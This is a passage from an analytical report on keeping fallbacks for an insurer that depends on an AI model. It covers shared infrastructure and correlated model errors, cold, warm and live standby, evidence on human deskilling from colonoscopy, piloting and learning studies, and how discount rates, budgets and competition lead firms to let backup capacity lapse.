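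Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI also apologized to its "compute partners". AI companies may therefore depend on a competitor's machines. An insurer with contracts for two models should ask both suppliers where their models run, because a power failure at a shared data center could stop both.

A fallback model can also be subject to the same government as the model it replaces. Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, cited the June order against Anthropic when he argued that customers need sole control of the "off switch" (Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*). Pelosi competes with Anthropic for customers, but his point is sound. A second American model protects the insurer from a ban on one company, but not from an order covering all advanced American models. A foreign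 supplier is subject to its own government, so the insurer would exchange one political risk for another unless it ran an open-weight model itself.

Regional availability can also limit the choice of model. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate of Verint's five finalists but was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions Verint compared. Qwen3-32B was available in all four but could not process files, so Verint chose two models.

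Shared errors are harder to avoid than a shared data center. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

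Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, then by the formula this should cut the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering one model's error rate from 20 to 15 percent while the correlation stays at 0.36 would cut that share slightly more, from 9.8 to 8.1 percent. The insurer should therefore not accept a much less accurate fallback just because it comes from another family.

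The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, accepting 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for pairs from the same family.

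In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors were so similar that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Even so, agreement between the insurer's two models is weak evidence that they settled a claim correctly.

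Shared errors matter most when the insurer drops the incumbent because of its mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how to look for a better replacement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. An insurer that knows which claims its incumbent misreads can test other models individually on those claims, instead of taking a vote, and has a good chance of finding one that reads them correctly.

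The format of the test also matters. Chen gave 18 models a set of difficult science questions without the multiple-choice options, and all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions that every model completed. With the options, there was almost no question that every model got wrong. The insurer should have each model write out a full settlement, because choosing from a list could hide the cases they all get wrong.

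### Cold, warm and live standby

A cold standby is a second model that the insurer has a contract for but doesn't run. A warm standby handles a small share of claims and takes part in drills. A live standby handles a large share every day and can take the rest within minutes.

The next table extends the earlier pricing example, with invented figures for live standby. The upkeep covers the whole fallback, including people.

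| Standby | Yearly upkeep | Readiness | Saving if it works | Yearly gain, trigger every 10 years | Yearly gain, trigger every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $0.15 million | 0.60 | $5 million | $0.15 million | $0.60 million |
| Warm | $0.50 million | 0.80 | $10 million | $0.30 million | $1.50 million |
| Live | $0.90 million | 0.92 | $11 million | $0.11 million | $1.63 million |

Each increase in readiness costs more than the last. The first $0.15 million adds 60 percentage points, the next $0.35 million adds 20, and the last $0.4 million adds 12. Warm standby is still much better than cold, mainly because a faster switch doubles the saving. Live standby is better than warm only if triggers come more often than about once in five years. A hospital or a payment network, which could lose a great deal in the first hour, would have a stronger case for live standby.

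Live standby may also cost less than the table indicates. The second model does useful work every day, so the insurer should count only the extra expense of running two systems, such as testing every change twice and losing volume discounts. If the two models are similar in quality and price, that extra expense could be well under $0.9 million.

A faster switch does not help when one event stops both models. If a tenth of triggers stopped both, readiness would fall to 0.72 for warm standby and 0.83 for live. With a trigger every ten years, the yearly gain would be $0.22 million for warm standby and only about $0.01 million for live. If the insurer could remove the shared cause by paying $50,000 a year to host the second model on a different cloud, the gain from warm standby would rise to $0.25 million a year. The insurer should therefore pay for the separate cloud before a faster switch.

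## How fast does human expertise fade, and what does it cost to keep?

Half of the insurer's $0.5 million yearly upkeep pays for claims handlers, and that money is wasted if they can no longer settle claims without the AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who back up a machine tend to lose the ability to replace it. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle. As the machine improves, they get less practice, and the cases that still reach them get harder.

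Bainbridge also noticed that the people supervising newly automated plants had learned the work by doing it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. Handlers the insurer hires next year may likewise never learn to settle claims, which is a separate problem from the risk that its present handlers forget how.

### Experts who work with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the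 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening program at the start of 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload would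 explain that more easily than a loss of unassisted skill.

Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that later correspondence disputed the causal interpretation and that the Budzyń paper now carries a corrigendum.

If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. To rule out other explanations, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. That argument is an equally good reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas in three months.

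*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But a lasting loss is still possible, because the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

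In a more encouraging Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, treats the loss of unassisted skill as an early signal because the evidence came from a single before-and-after study.

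These doctors all kept doing the job. With a polyp detector, the doctor still steers the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas the insurer's AI settles most claims with no human involved. Research on skills that people stop using altogether is less reassuring. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Arthur and colleagues, combined many earlier studies and found that the loss grew with time and averaged about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Skill at mental tasks declined more than skill at physical ones.

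Pilots show a similar pattern. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what navigation step came next and recognizing failed instruments. Without an earlier test of the same pilots, the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. But settling a claim is much more like navigating than like holding an aircraft level, so the insurer should expect its handlers' judgment to fade before routine skills such as typing.

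### People who never learn

The evidence on beginners comes mostly from randomized experiments, which makes it easier to interpret. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional programmers learn a new software library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterward and did not finish significantly faster, according to the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Programmers who delegated the work to the AI seemed to learn less than those who stayed engaged with it. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may simply have delegated less.

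In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students math practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

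Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Access to AI during a study session raised students' learning gains by about a quarter on a test taken without AI, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. Students who had the AI explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

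These results conflict less than they seem to. A trainee at the insurer may learn faster by asking the AI why a policy excludes flood damage than by using only a manual, but may learn very little by approving the AI's settlements all day. The experiments lasted minutes or weeks, though, so they didn't directly test the effects of training this way for three years.

The insurer would struggle to tell these trainees apart by their daily work. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI than they could without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users who showed stronger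 signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had made the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. Those contests probably select people who use AI without letting it replace their practice. The insurer could select such trainees by testing them without AI before counting them as part of its fallback.

### How much practice a person needs

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that uses an AI and chooses engagement, *h*, the share of each worker's work that goes through the worker even when the AI is working. The model separates the AI's capability, α, which is the quality of its output when it works, from its reliability. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone, at skill level *s*.

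Engagement lowers output now if the worker is less capable than the AI. Suppose the AI gets 90 percent of claims right when it works and a handler alone gets 60 percent right. Output while the AI is working is

α − δ*h*(α − *s*)

where δ measures how strongly the handler's involvement affects the result. If δ is 0.5 and a third of the work goes through the handler, accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent. A firm that cared only about this year would leave everything to the AI.

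It may still involve the handler in order to preserve the skill it will need when the AI fails. In the model, a worker forgets when the AI works and does the task for them, and learns by staying involved:

forgetting = γ(1 − *h*)(1 − π)(α − *s*)

learning = φ*h*π(1 − π)(α − *s*)

Here γ is the rate of forgetting and φ the rate of learning. The product π(1 − π) reflects an assumption that people learn best from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, because they need both good examples and practice on their own. Skill holds steady when the two amounts are equal. The factors (1 − π) and (α − *s*) then cancel, which leaves φ*h*π = γ(1 − *h*), or

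*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

With γ at 0.05 and φ at 1, a worker needs to handle 33 percent of the work if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 83 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. The formula expresses Bainbridge's irony, since a more reliable AI requires the worker to do more of the work to stay prepared. In the example above, keeping the worker engaged enough to cover for the more reliable AI would reduce accuracy from 90 to 77.5 percent while the AI is working. The firm would lose two and a half times as much accuracy as it would with the less reliable AI, to prepare for a failure that is a tenth as likely.

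The percentages depend on rates that nobody has measured well. Bauer uses the same formula with different assumed rates and gets 92 percent for radiology, also with an AI that fails 10 percent of the time. The percentages also depend on how the equations model forgetting. Singh and colleagues assume that people forget faster the further they are behind the AI, and that anyone better than the AI never forgets. If people instead forget in proportion to what they know, the handler in the example would need to do 50 percent of the work rather than 33.

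Practicing less than the minimum slows the loss but doesn't stop it. In another paper, *Three Ceilings* (2026), Bauer concludes that a firm should therefore either practice just above the minimum or give up the skill. This advice is too strict for a firm that needs its fallback for only a few more years, since slowing the loss may be enough. Caosun and Aral show that even a firm that looks ahead may rationally accept losing the skill.

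### Practice that does not wait for a failure

In the formula, practice depends on the AI's failures, which Bauer calls "the only learning events". Singh and colleagues do not claim that people learn only from these failures, and the evidence is against that claim. The best doctors in Okumura's study kept improving while using AI that mostly worked, and some students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned from the AI's explanations.

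Singh and colleagues also test versions of their model in which people learn something even when nothing goes wrong. If an ordinary case teaches κ times as much as a failure, one of these versions gives a minimum of

*h* = γ / [φ(π + κ) + γ]

The next table compares the two assumptions, with γ at 0.05 and φ at 1 as before.

| The AI fails in | Minimum share if only failures teach | Minimum share if ordinary cases teach a fifth as much |
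|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% | 14% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
| 1% | 83% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 20% |

The minimum still rises as the AI improves, but it never goes above 20 percent. If people learned as much from every case as they do from a failure, the minimum would be just under 5 percent however reliable the AI was.

A firm can help people learn more from ordinary cases by having them work on each case before they see the AI's answer. A handler who has to settle a claim alone gets the same practice whether or not the AI would have been right. Singh and colleagues list similar measures from medicine, including places where doctors work without AI and a minimum number of unaided cases before a doctor may use it. They also mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before turning to AI.

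Having people decide first and the AI check afterward also avoids much of the lost output in the model. If the AI reviews the handler's settlement before the insurer pays, it can catch many of the handler's mistakes. The insurer still pays for the handler's time, but its customers don't have to get worse decisions.

Bainbridge proposed that operators briefly take manual control in each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator. An airline needs expensive equipment for simulator training, but the insurer already has thousands of closed claims that handlers can settle again and compare with the known outcome. Bainbridge also pointed out that simulators can't prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen. Old claims won't prepare handlers for a new kind of fraud or a month of angry phone calls, so they should also practice on some live claims.

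The Polish centers' arrangement would suit the insurer well. If the insurer switched the AI off for some claims at random, its handlers would get regular practice and it would find out how well they do without help.

### Whom to keep in practice

The minimum applies to each worker, not to the company's whole workload, which makes it much less expensive to meet. At 20 minutes each, settling all 100,000 of the insurer's yearly claims by hand would take about 33,000 hours, or 21 full-time handlers working 1,600 hours each. At $60 an hour, they would cost $2 million a year, far more than the whole fallback is worth.

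The insurer's $250,000 buys about 4,200 hours. If 21 people split those hours, each would spend 12.5 percent of their time on claims. That is below the 33 percent minimum for an AI that fails 10 percent of the time, so all 21 would slowly lose their skill. If three people split the hours, each would spend about 87 percent of their time on claims, which is enough even for an AI that fails 1 percent of the time. The insurer would therefore have a better fallback if it gave the hours to a small team that practices constantly than if it spread them across a large staff.

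In Singh and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm whose workers can't leave engages its least skilled workers most, because they learn fastest and earn the lowest wages. It trains them only to an adequate level. A more capable AI doesn't change this level, but a more reliable one lowers it, because the firm will need the workers less often.

The result changes if workers can move to another employer. They prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so a firm also involves workers to attract them. This favors workers just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and their extra skill is worth most in the job market. A more capable AI then leads the firm to involve them more. A more reliable AI can increase or decrease their involvement, because it reduces both the harm from failures and the chances to learn.

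Mobility can also discourage training, since skilled workers may leave. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms trains its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other trains nobody and earns 7.73 because it later hires people the first has trained.

The insurer should probably keep its best handlers in practice, even if they can't easily leave. Workers in the model don't interact, so nobody checks a colleague's decision or teaches a trainee. An adequate handler may not be good enough to check a second AI model's settlements or take the hardest cases.

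A team of three is also fragile. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that a group finds it harder to rebuild a skill as it loses the mentors and routines that support it. With figures invented for illustration, a group that uses AI at an intensity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at about 71 percent of its maximum capacity. At 0.6 it eventually loses all of it. A group that could easily hire teachers from outside would recover more smoothly, but the example shows how a firm that has seen only a modest decline could misjudge the effect of using AI slightly more. The insurer would be wise to pay for a trainee before one of its three handlers retires.

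### When people cannot take over

The three handlers can settle about 12,500 claims a year, or an eighth of the total, and no amount of practice would let them settle the rest. Many organizations will reach this limit as they reduce their staff. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, with engineers approving it. If those engineers lost the AI, they would have to write four times as much code as they do now to keep up.

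A clinic that loses its AI system may do best to offer a simpler service. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. A clinic that had cut its staff to match would need about 79 percent more reading capacity to return to double reading immediately. But reading each scan once takes roughly half the work of double reading, so the remaining staff could probably still screen every woman. They would miss some cancers that a second reader would have caught, but that may be better than canceling appointments.

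Some tasks must be done too quickly for people to take over from an AI system. Nobody can check a card payment in the fraction of a second before a shop needs an answer. A bank that lost its fraud model could instead apply fixed rules and lower spending limits, and have staff review only the largest payments. Remote specialists can guide Waymo's driverless cars when the road ahead is ambiguous, but a few specialists could not drive the whole fleet if its software failed, so the only safe fallback would be to stop the cars.

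The difficulty of a task is a less definite limit on whether people can take over from an AI. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors working without AI scored 74 percent on diagnostic cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Doctors would still be a useful fallback, though less accurate than the AI. But if an insurer's AI sets prices from thousands of variables, no employee could reproduce its work or tell whether a second model had done it well. The insurer could go back to a simple price table and sell fewer kinds of policy until it had a replacement it could test.

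For claims, the insurer could combine several of these measures. It receives about 1,920 claims a week, and its three handlers can settle about 240 of them. If it lost both of its models, the backlog would grow by almost 1,700 claims a week. If fixed rules could settle the simplest 60 percent, the backlog would grow by about 530 a week. The handlers could then take the urgent and expensive claims first, and the insurer could make partial payments to people who had to wait. That would be tolerable for a few weeks, but the backlog would be close to 14,000 claims after six months, so the insurer would still need another model.

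## Why do budgets and discount rates let the option lapse?

Each year's budget decides whether the insurer keeps its claims handlers, second contract and drills. An option with steady upkeep like this one is worth keeping at any discount rate, because its costs and expected savings arrive together. Even a very impatient finance director would renew it if they believed the insurer's figures. Such cuts are often explained by discounting, on the grounds that a manager who cares little about the future won't pay today to avoid a distant loss, but that doesn't explain cutting an option like the insurer's.

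Discounting can change the decision when the costs come early and the benefits come late.

### Paying now for protection later

Suppose the insurer has no fallback yet. Building one would cost $3 million now and $0.3 million a year in upkeep, and would save an average of $0.8 million a year for ten years, a net saving of $0.5 million a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, the ten years of net savings are worth $3.86 million today, so the insurer should build the fallback. At 15 percent they are worth $2.51 million, so it should not. The break-even rate is about 10.6 percent.

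A short time horizon can do more damage than a high discount rate. A manager who expects to leave in four years and counts only the savings until then would value them at $1.77 million at 5 percent. Even undiscounted, those savings total only $2 million, so the manager would reject the fallback at any discount rate.

Firms' hurdle rates are high enough to matter. Gormsen and Huber's *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023) found an average of 15.7 percent in conference calls between managers and financial analysts from 2002 to 2021. Firms put their cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders expect, at 8.4 percent on average. Some of the difference arises because many firms raise the hurdle rate to cover head-office costs that their project forecasts leave out.

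A later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), puts the average gap at 3 percentage points. Even that gap would lead the insurer to reject the fallback, which, after the $3 million building cost, gains $0.30 million at 8.4 percent but loses $0.10 million at 11.4 percent. On a call in early 2014, the software company Intuit gave its cost of capital as about 9 or 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate as 15 percent. Intuit would have approved this fallback at its cost of capital but rejected it at its hurdle rate.

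Not every firm adds a margin. In a survey of 295 finance practitioners by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US trade body, 62 percent said they use their cost of capital as the hurdle rate and 38 percent said they set the hurdle higher (2026 AFP Cost of Capital Survey Report). These shares would fit a 3-point average gap if the firms that add a margin add about 8 points, though that average comes from a different sample.

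Most firms also change their discount rate less than once in five years, according to Gormsen and Huber, so a rate set when borrowing was expensive can keep blocking projects long after borrowing becomes cheap.

### The right rate for a payoff in bad times

Investors want a higher return from a project that pays well only when the economy does, because it will disappoint them when their other investments are also losing money. By the same reasoning, they should accept a lower return from a project that pays when times are bad. The capital asset pricing model, which Gormsen and Huber describe as the one practitioners use most, expresses this as

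required return = riskless rate + β × market premium

where β measures how strongly the payoff rises and falls with the stock market, and the market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares.

With a riskless rate of 4 percent and a premium of 5 percent, an ordinary project with a β of 1 should earn 9 percent. If the fallback's savings are unrelated to the market, β is zero and the right rate is 4 percent. If AI suppliers tend to fail during slumps, β is negative, and at −0.5 the rate is 1.5 percent. The insurer would gain about $1.9 million by building the fallback if it discounted the savings at 1.5 percent and the predictable upkeep at 4 percent, but would lose $0.56 million at the average hurdle rate of 15.7 percent.

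Any estimate of β is a guess. A supplier's bankruptcy probably has some connection with the stock market, while a government ban has no obvious one. But even at a β of zero, the fallback gains about $1.1 million, so the case for a low discount rate does not depend on suppliers failing during market slumps.

Most firms apply one discount rate to all their projects. In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011) named this mistake after the weighted average cost of capital. A project that pays a dollar a year forever is worth $12.50 at 8 percent and $10 at 10 percent, so using 10 percent when 8 is right undervalues it by a fifth. They found that US conglomerates invested too little in divisions that were safer than their main business and too much in riskier ones. The bias was weaker where the chief executive owned more of the company. The study covered whole divisions, not backup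 systems, but a firm that undervalues a safe division for this reason should undervalue a hedge even more.

Some firms make things worse by raising the hurdle rate when the outlook is uncertain, because they become less willing to build a fallback just when they are more likely to need one. Treasury News Network reports from the AFP survey that 48 percent do so. AFP lists geopolitics and regulation among the reasons for adjusting the rate, and government action also took Claude away from the Pentagon and Fable 5 away from everyone.

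In the same survey, 63 percent rely on pessimistic or worst-case scenarios when they evaluate projects. Such scenarios favor a fallback if the insurer applies them to the whole company, because the worst case is then losing its claims system, which is when it needs the fallback. If the insurer evaluates the fallback as a separate project, the worst case is ten years in which nobody needs it.

### The augmentation trap

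People who decide how much work to give to AI may foresee the loss of skill and accept it anyway. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who chooses how heavily a worker uses AI, knowing exactly how much skill the worker will lose. In the simplest version, the worker's output is

*S* + α*u* − γ*u*²

where *S* is skill, *u* is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1, α is the help the AI gives, and γ makes each further bit of use less helpful. A worker's full skill is 1. With AI, skill drifts toward 1 − *u* at a rate κ. The best choice for someone with a discount rate of δ is then

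*u* = [α − κ/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

up to a maximum of 1. The term κ/(δ + κ) is today's value of the skill that AI use will destroy, and it shrinks as the decision-maker becomes more impatient.

The next table shows this calculation with α = 0.8, γ = 0.15 and κ = 0.3. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 10 percent to represent a ten-year career and 33 percent to represent a manager's three-year tenure.

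| | No AI | Ten-year planner chooses | Three-year manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Output at the start | 1 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Value today at 10 percent | 10 | 10.04 | 9.00 |

The ten-year planner gets 13 percent more output immediately. After about five years, output falls below its original level, and it ends up 4 percent below that level. The planner accepts this because, after discounting, the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call the result steady-state loss. The choice is not a mistake if the person who makes it also bears the loss.

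The manager with a three-year horizon hands all the work to the AI. Output falls below its original level after three and a half years, when the manager has probably left. Over the manager's horizon, this plan is worth 17 percent more than doing without AI, but for a worker with a ten-year career ahead, it is worth 10 percent less. This is the augmentation trap, in which someone with a shorter horizon, or with less use for the skill, decides for the people who will be worse off without the skill.

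A shorter horizon has a milder effect in one of the paper's own examples, where AI helps skilled workers more than unskilled ones. The three-year manager sets AI use at 0.26 instead of 0.14, and skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The effect can be far greater when AI helps beginners more. Workers who start below a certain skill level then lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. A shorter horizon raises that level. The same policy could therefore preserve the skills of the insurer's experienced handlers while its trainees lose theirs.

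The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, although some students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with it. It also leaves out the insurer's main worry, losing the AI, because the AI in the model never fails and no government bans it. Skill matters in the model only because it raises everyday output. If α were 1.3, a worker with no skill left would produce 1.15 with AI, more than a fully skilled worker without it. That would be a success by the model's measure, but the insurer would have nobody able to settle claims if it lost the system.

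### Why the savings show first

The fallback appears in the insurer's accounts as an expense with no matching income. Its benefit is a smaller loss in a year that may not have come yet, so the accounts can't show whether this year's spending was useful protection or waste.

If the finance director cancels the upkeep, the savings begin immediately, but the handlers forget gradually and the second model's connection takes time to break. The next table assumes readiness falls from 0.8 to zero over five years. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

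| Year after the cut | Readiness | Upkeep saved | Average protection lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A director who makes the cut and leaves within five years comes out ahead, because the director doesn't count the losses that come later. Discounting explains little of this, since over the long run the cut loses money at any discount rate below about 30 percent.

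The accounts would look even better than the table, because the protection lost is an average over triggers that may never come. There is a 74 percent chance that none comes in the first three years, in which case the accounts would show $1.5 million saved and nothing lost. Ordinary performance figures would not reveal the problem either. Caosun and Aral point out that AI raises output at first whether or not it does harm later, and they recommend regularly testing workers without it.

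Warning managers about deskilling may not be enough to prevent it. Singh and colleagues cite a BCG survey in which about half of business leaders already saw deskilling and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Caosun and Aral argue that awareness won't prevent the loss of skills, since a fully informed decision-maker may still choose it. They suggest tying managers' bonuses or promotions to how their workers' skills develop, with some of the reward arriving years later. The insurer could tie part of the finance director's bonus to a switching drill held three years after each budget.

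The delay may be much longer for a whole firm. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a company with junior and senior staff. In the main simulation, the company loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5 percent of its work by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. Its capacity to do work that the AI can't handle falls by 41 to 79 percent over the same period. The dates depend on an assumed path of AI adoption and a guess about how fast AI absorbs experts' knowledge, so the order of events is more believable than the timetable. But a finance director would give little weight to a loss that far away, because $1 million lost in 2050 is worth about $144,000 today at a discount rate of 8.4 percent, and $30,000 at 15.7 percent.

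Low AI prices can also make a cut look better than it is. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes a model in which a temporary period of cheap AI can leave people relying on it after the price goes back up, because their skills have eroded. A price rise is one of the triggers the insurer's option is meant for. If the insurer dismisses its handlers because AI is cheap this year, it may have to pay whatever the supplier asks later.

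### How managers make these choices

Managers can also get the decision wrong by their own standards. In *Managerial Risk in Information Technology Investments*, Khan (2012) asked 223 US IT professionals to decide what to do with hypothetical, half-finished projects. When the better choice was to abandon the project and accept a small, certain loss, 19.3 percent failed to abandon a small project and 40.8 percent a large one. When the better choice was a risky expansion, 51.1 percent turned it down for a small project and 60.1 percent for a large one.

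Khan attributes the mistakes to framing, where people gamble to escape a certain loss but play safe to protect a gain. The experiment is better evidence of the mistakes than of their cause. For framing, Khan tested only whether the share of right answers differed from zero, which it would have done even if people had guessed at random. The effect of project size is more convincing because Khan compared the same people's answers about small and large projects.

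If Khan is right about framing, it discourages keeping a fallback. Upkeep is a certain loss, and going without a fallback is a gamble on avoiding a larger one. People do buy fire insurance, so they don't always choose the gamble, but listing upkeep on a separate budget line makes it more tempting.

Khan also found that only 47.5 percent of people made the right choice on both of two small, independent projects. When Khan combined the outcomes so that the best pair of choices was obvious, 92 percent picked it. The insurer could present its budget the same way. Without a fallback, losing the AI system costs it $1.2 million a year on average. With one, the average loss is $0.4 million and the upkeep is $0.5 million, for a total of $0.9 million. A finance director can compare those two totals more easily than judge a bill for handlers who settled hardly any claims.

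Reluctance to abandon a system also makes the option less valuable, unless a ban forces the switch. Suppose every trigger were a matter of judgment, such as a gradual rise in errors, and the insurer's managers failed to act 40.8 percent of the time. The fallback would then save only $0.47 million a year, less than its upkeep.

An option can lapse through procrastination too. Khan models managers with a present bias, who give less weight to everything after today. Suppose a switching drill costs $50,000 and brings later benefits worth $60,000, and the manager values anything in the future at 70 percent. The benefits then feel worth $42,000, less than the $50,000 the drill would cost today, so the manager postpones it. Holding it next quarter looks sensible, because a cost that far off feels like $35,000 and the benefits still feel like $42,000. But when next quarter comes, the cost is immediate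 and feels like the full $50,000, so the manager postpones the drill again.

In Khan's theoretical model, such managers are more likely to abandon a project late when its salvage value falls slowly. A fallback that decays slowly encourages the same delay, because missing any one drill does little harm.

Khan's scenarios gave the payoffs and the uncertainty, but a finance director has to judge from experience how often triggers occur, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. If triggers come once in ten years, about three-quarters of managers with three-year terms will never see one and may conclude that the insurer doesn't need a fallback. The rest will see at least one and may think triggers are far more common than they are. In most budget meetings, the people who have never seen a trigger will outnumber those who have.

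### When the finance director is right

A director may cut the fallback after calculating that it is no longer worth its cost. The model by Singh and colleagues implies that a better AI can make the fallback less likely to be needed and raise the cost of keeping its handlers in practice, even if their pay never rises. If upkeep grows by 5 percent a year from $0.5 million, it will overtake the $0.8 million average saving in about ten years. If triggers also become 5 percent rarer each year, this will take about five years.

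High hurdle rates also have a defense. Managers told analysts that a stable rate discourages executives from expanding their departments for their own benefit. The insurer's head of claims, for example, has a reason to exaggerate the fallback's value because their team provides part of it. Gormsen and Huber also found that firms with higher rates earn higher returns on their projects.

But a high discount rate does little to guard against that kind of exaggeration. Suppose the existing fallback saves $0.4 million a year, but the head of claims says it saves $0.8 million. If upkeep is $0.5 million a year, the false figure makes the fallback look worth keeping at a discount rate of 5 percent or 50 percent. A director who doubts the claim should ask how the fallback performed in its last drill instead of raising the discount rate.

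## Why does competition discourage paying for the option?

A finance director who believes the insurer's figures may still cut the fallback because a competitor has already cut its own. The competitor saves $0.5 million a year, while the insurer benefits from its fallback only when a trigger comes. The insurer's upkeep and losses average $0.9 million a year, compared with $1.2 million for an insurer without a fallback. But a trigger comes only once in ten years on average, so the competitor has lower costs in most years.

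### Lasting until a trigger

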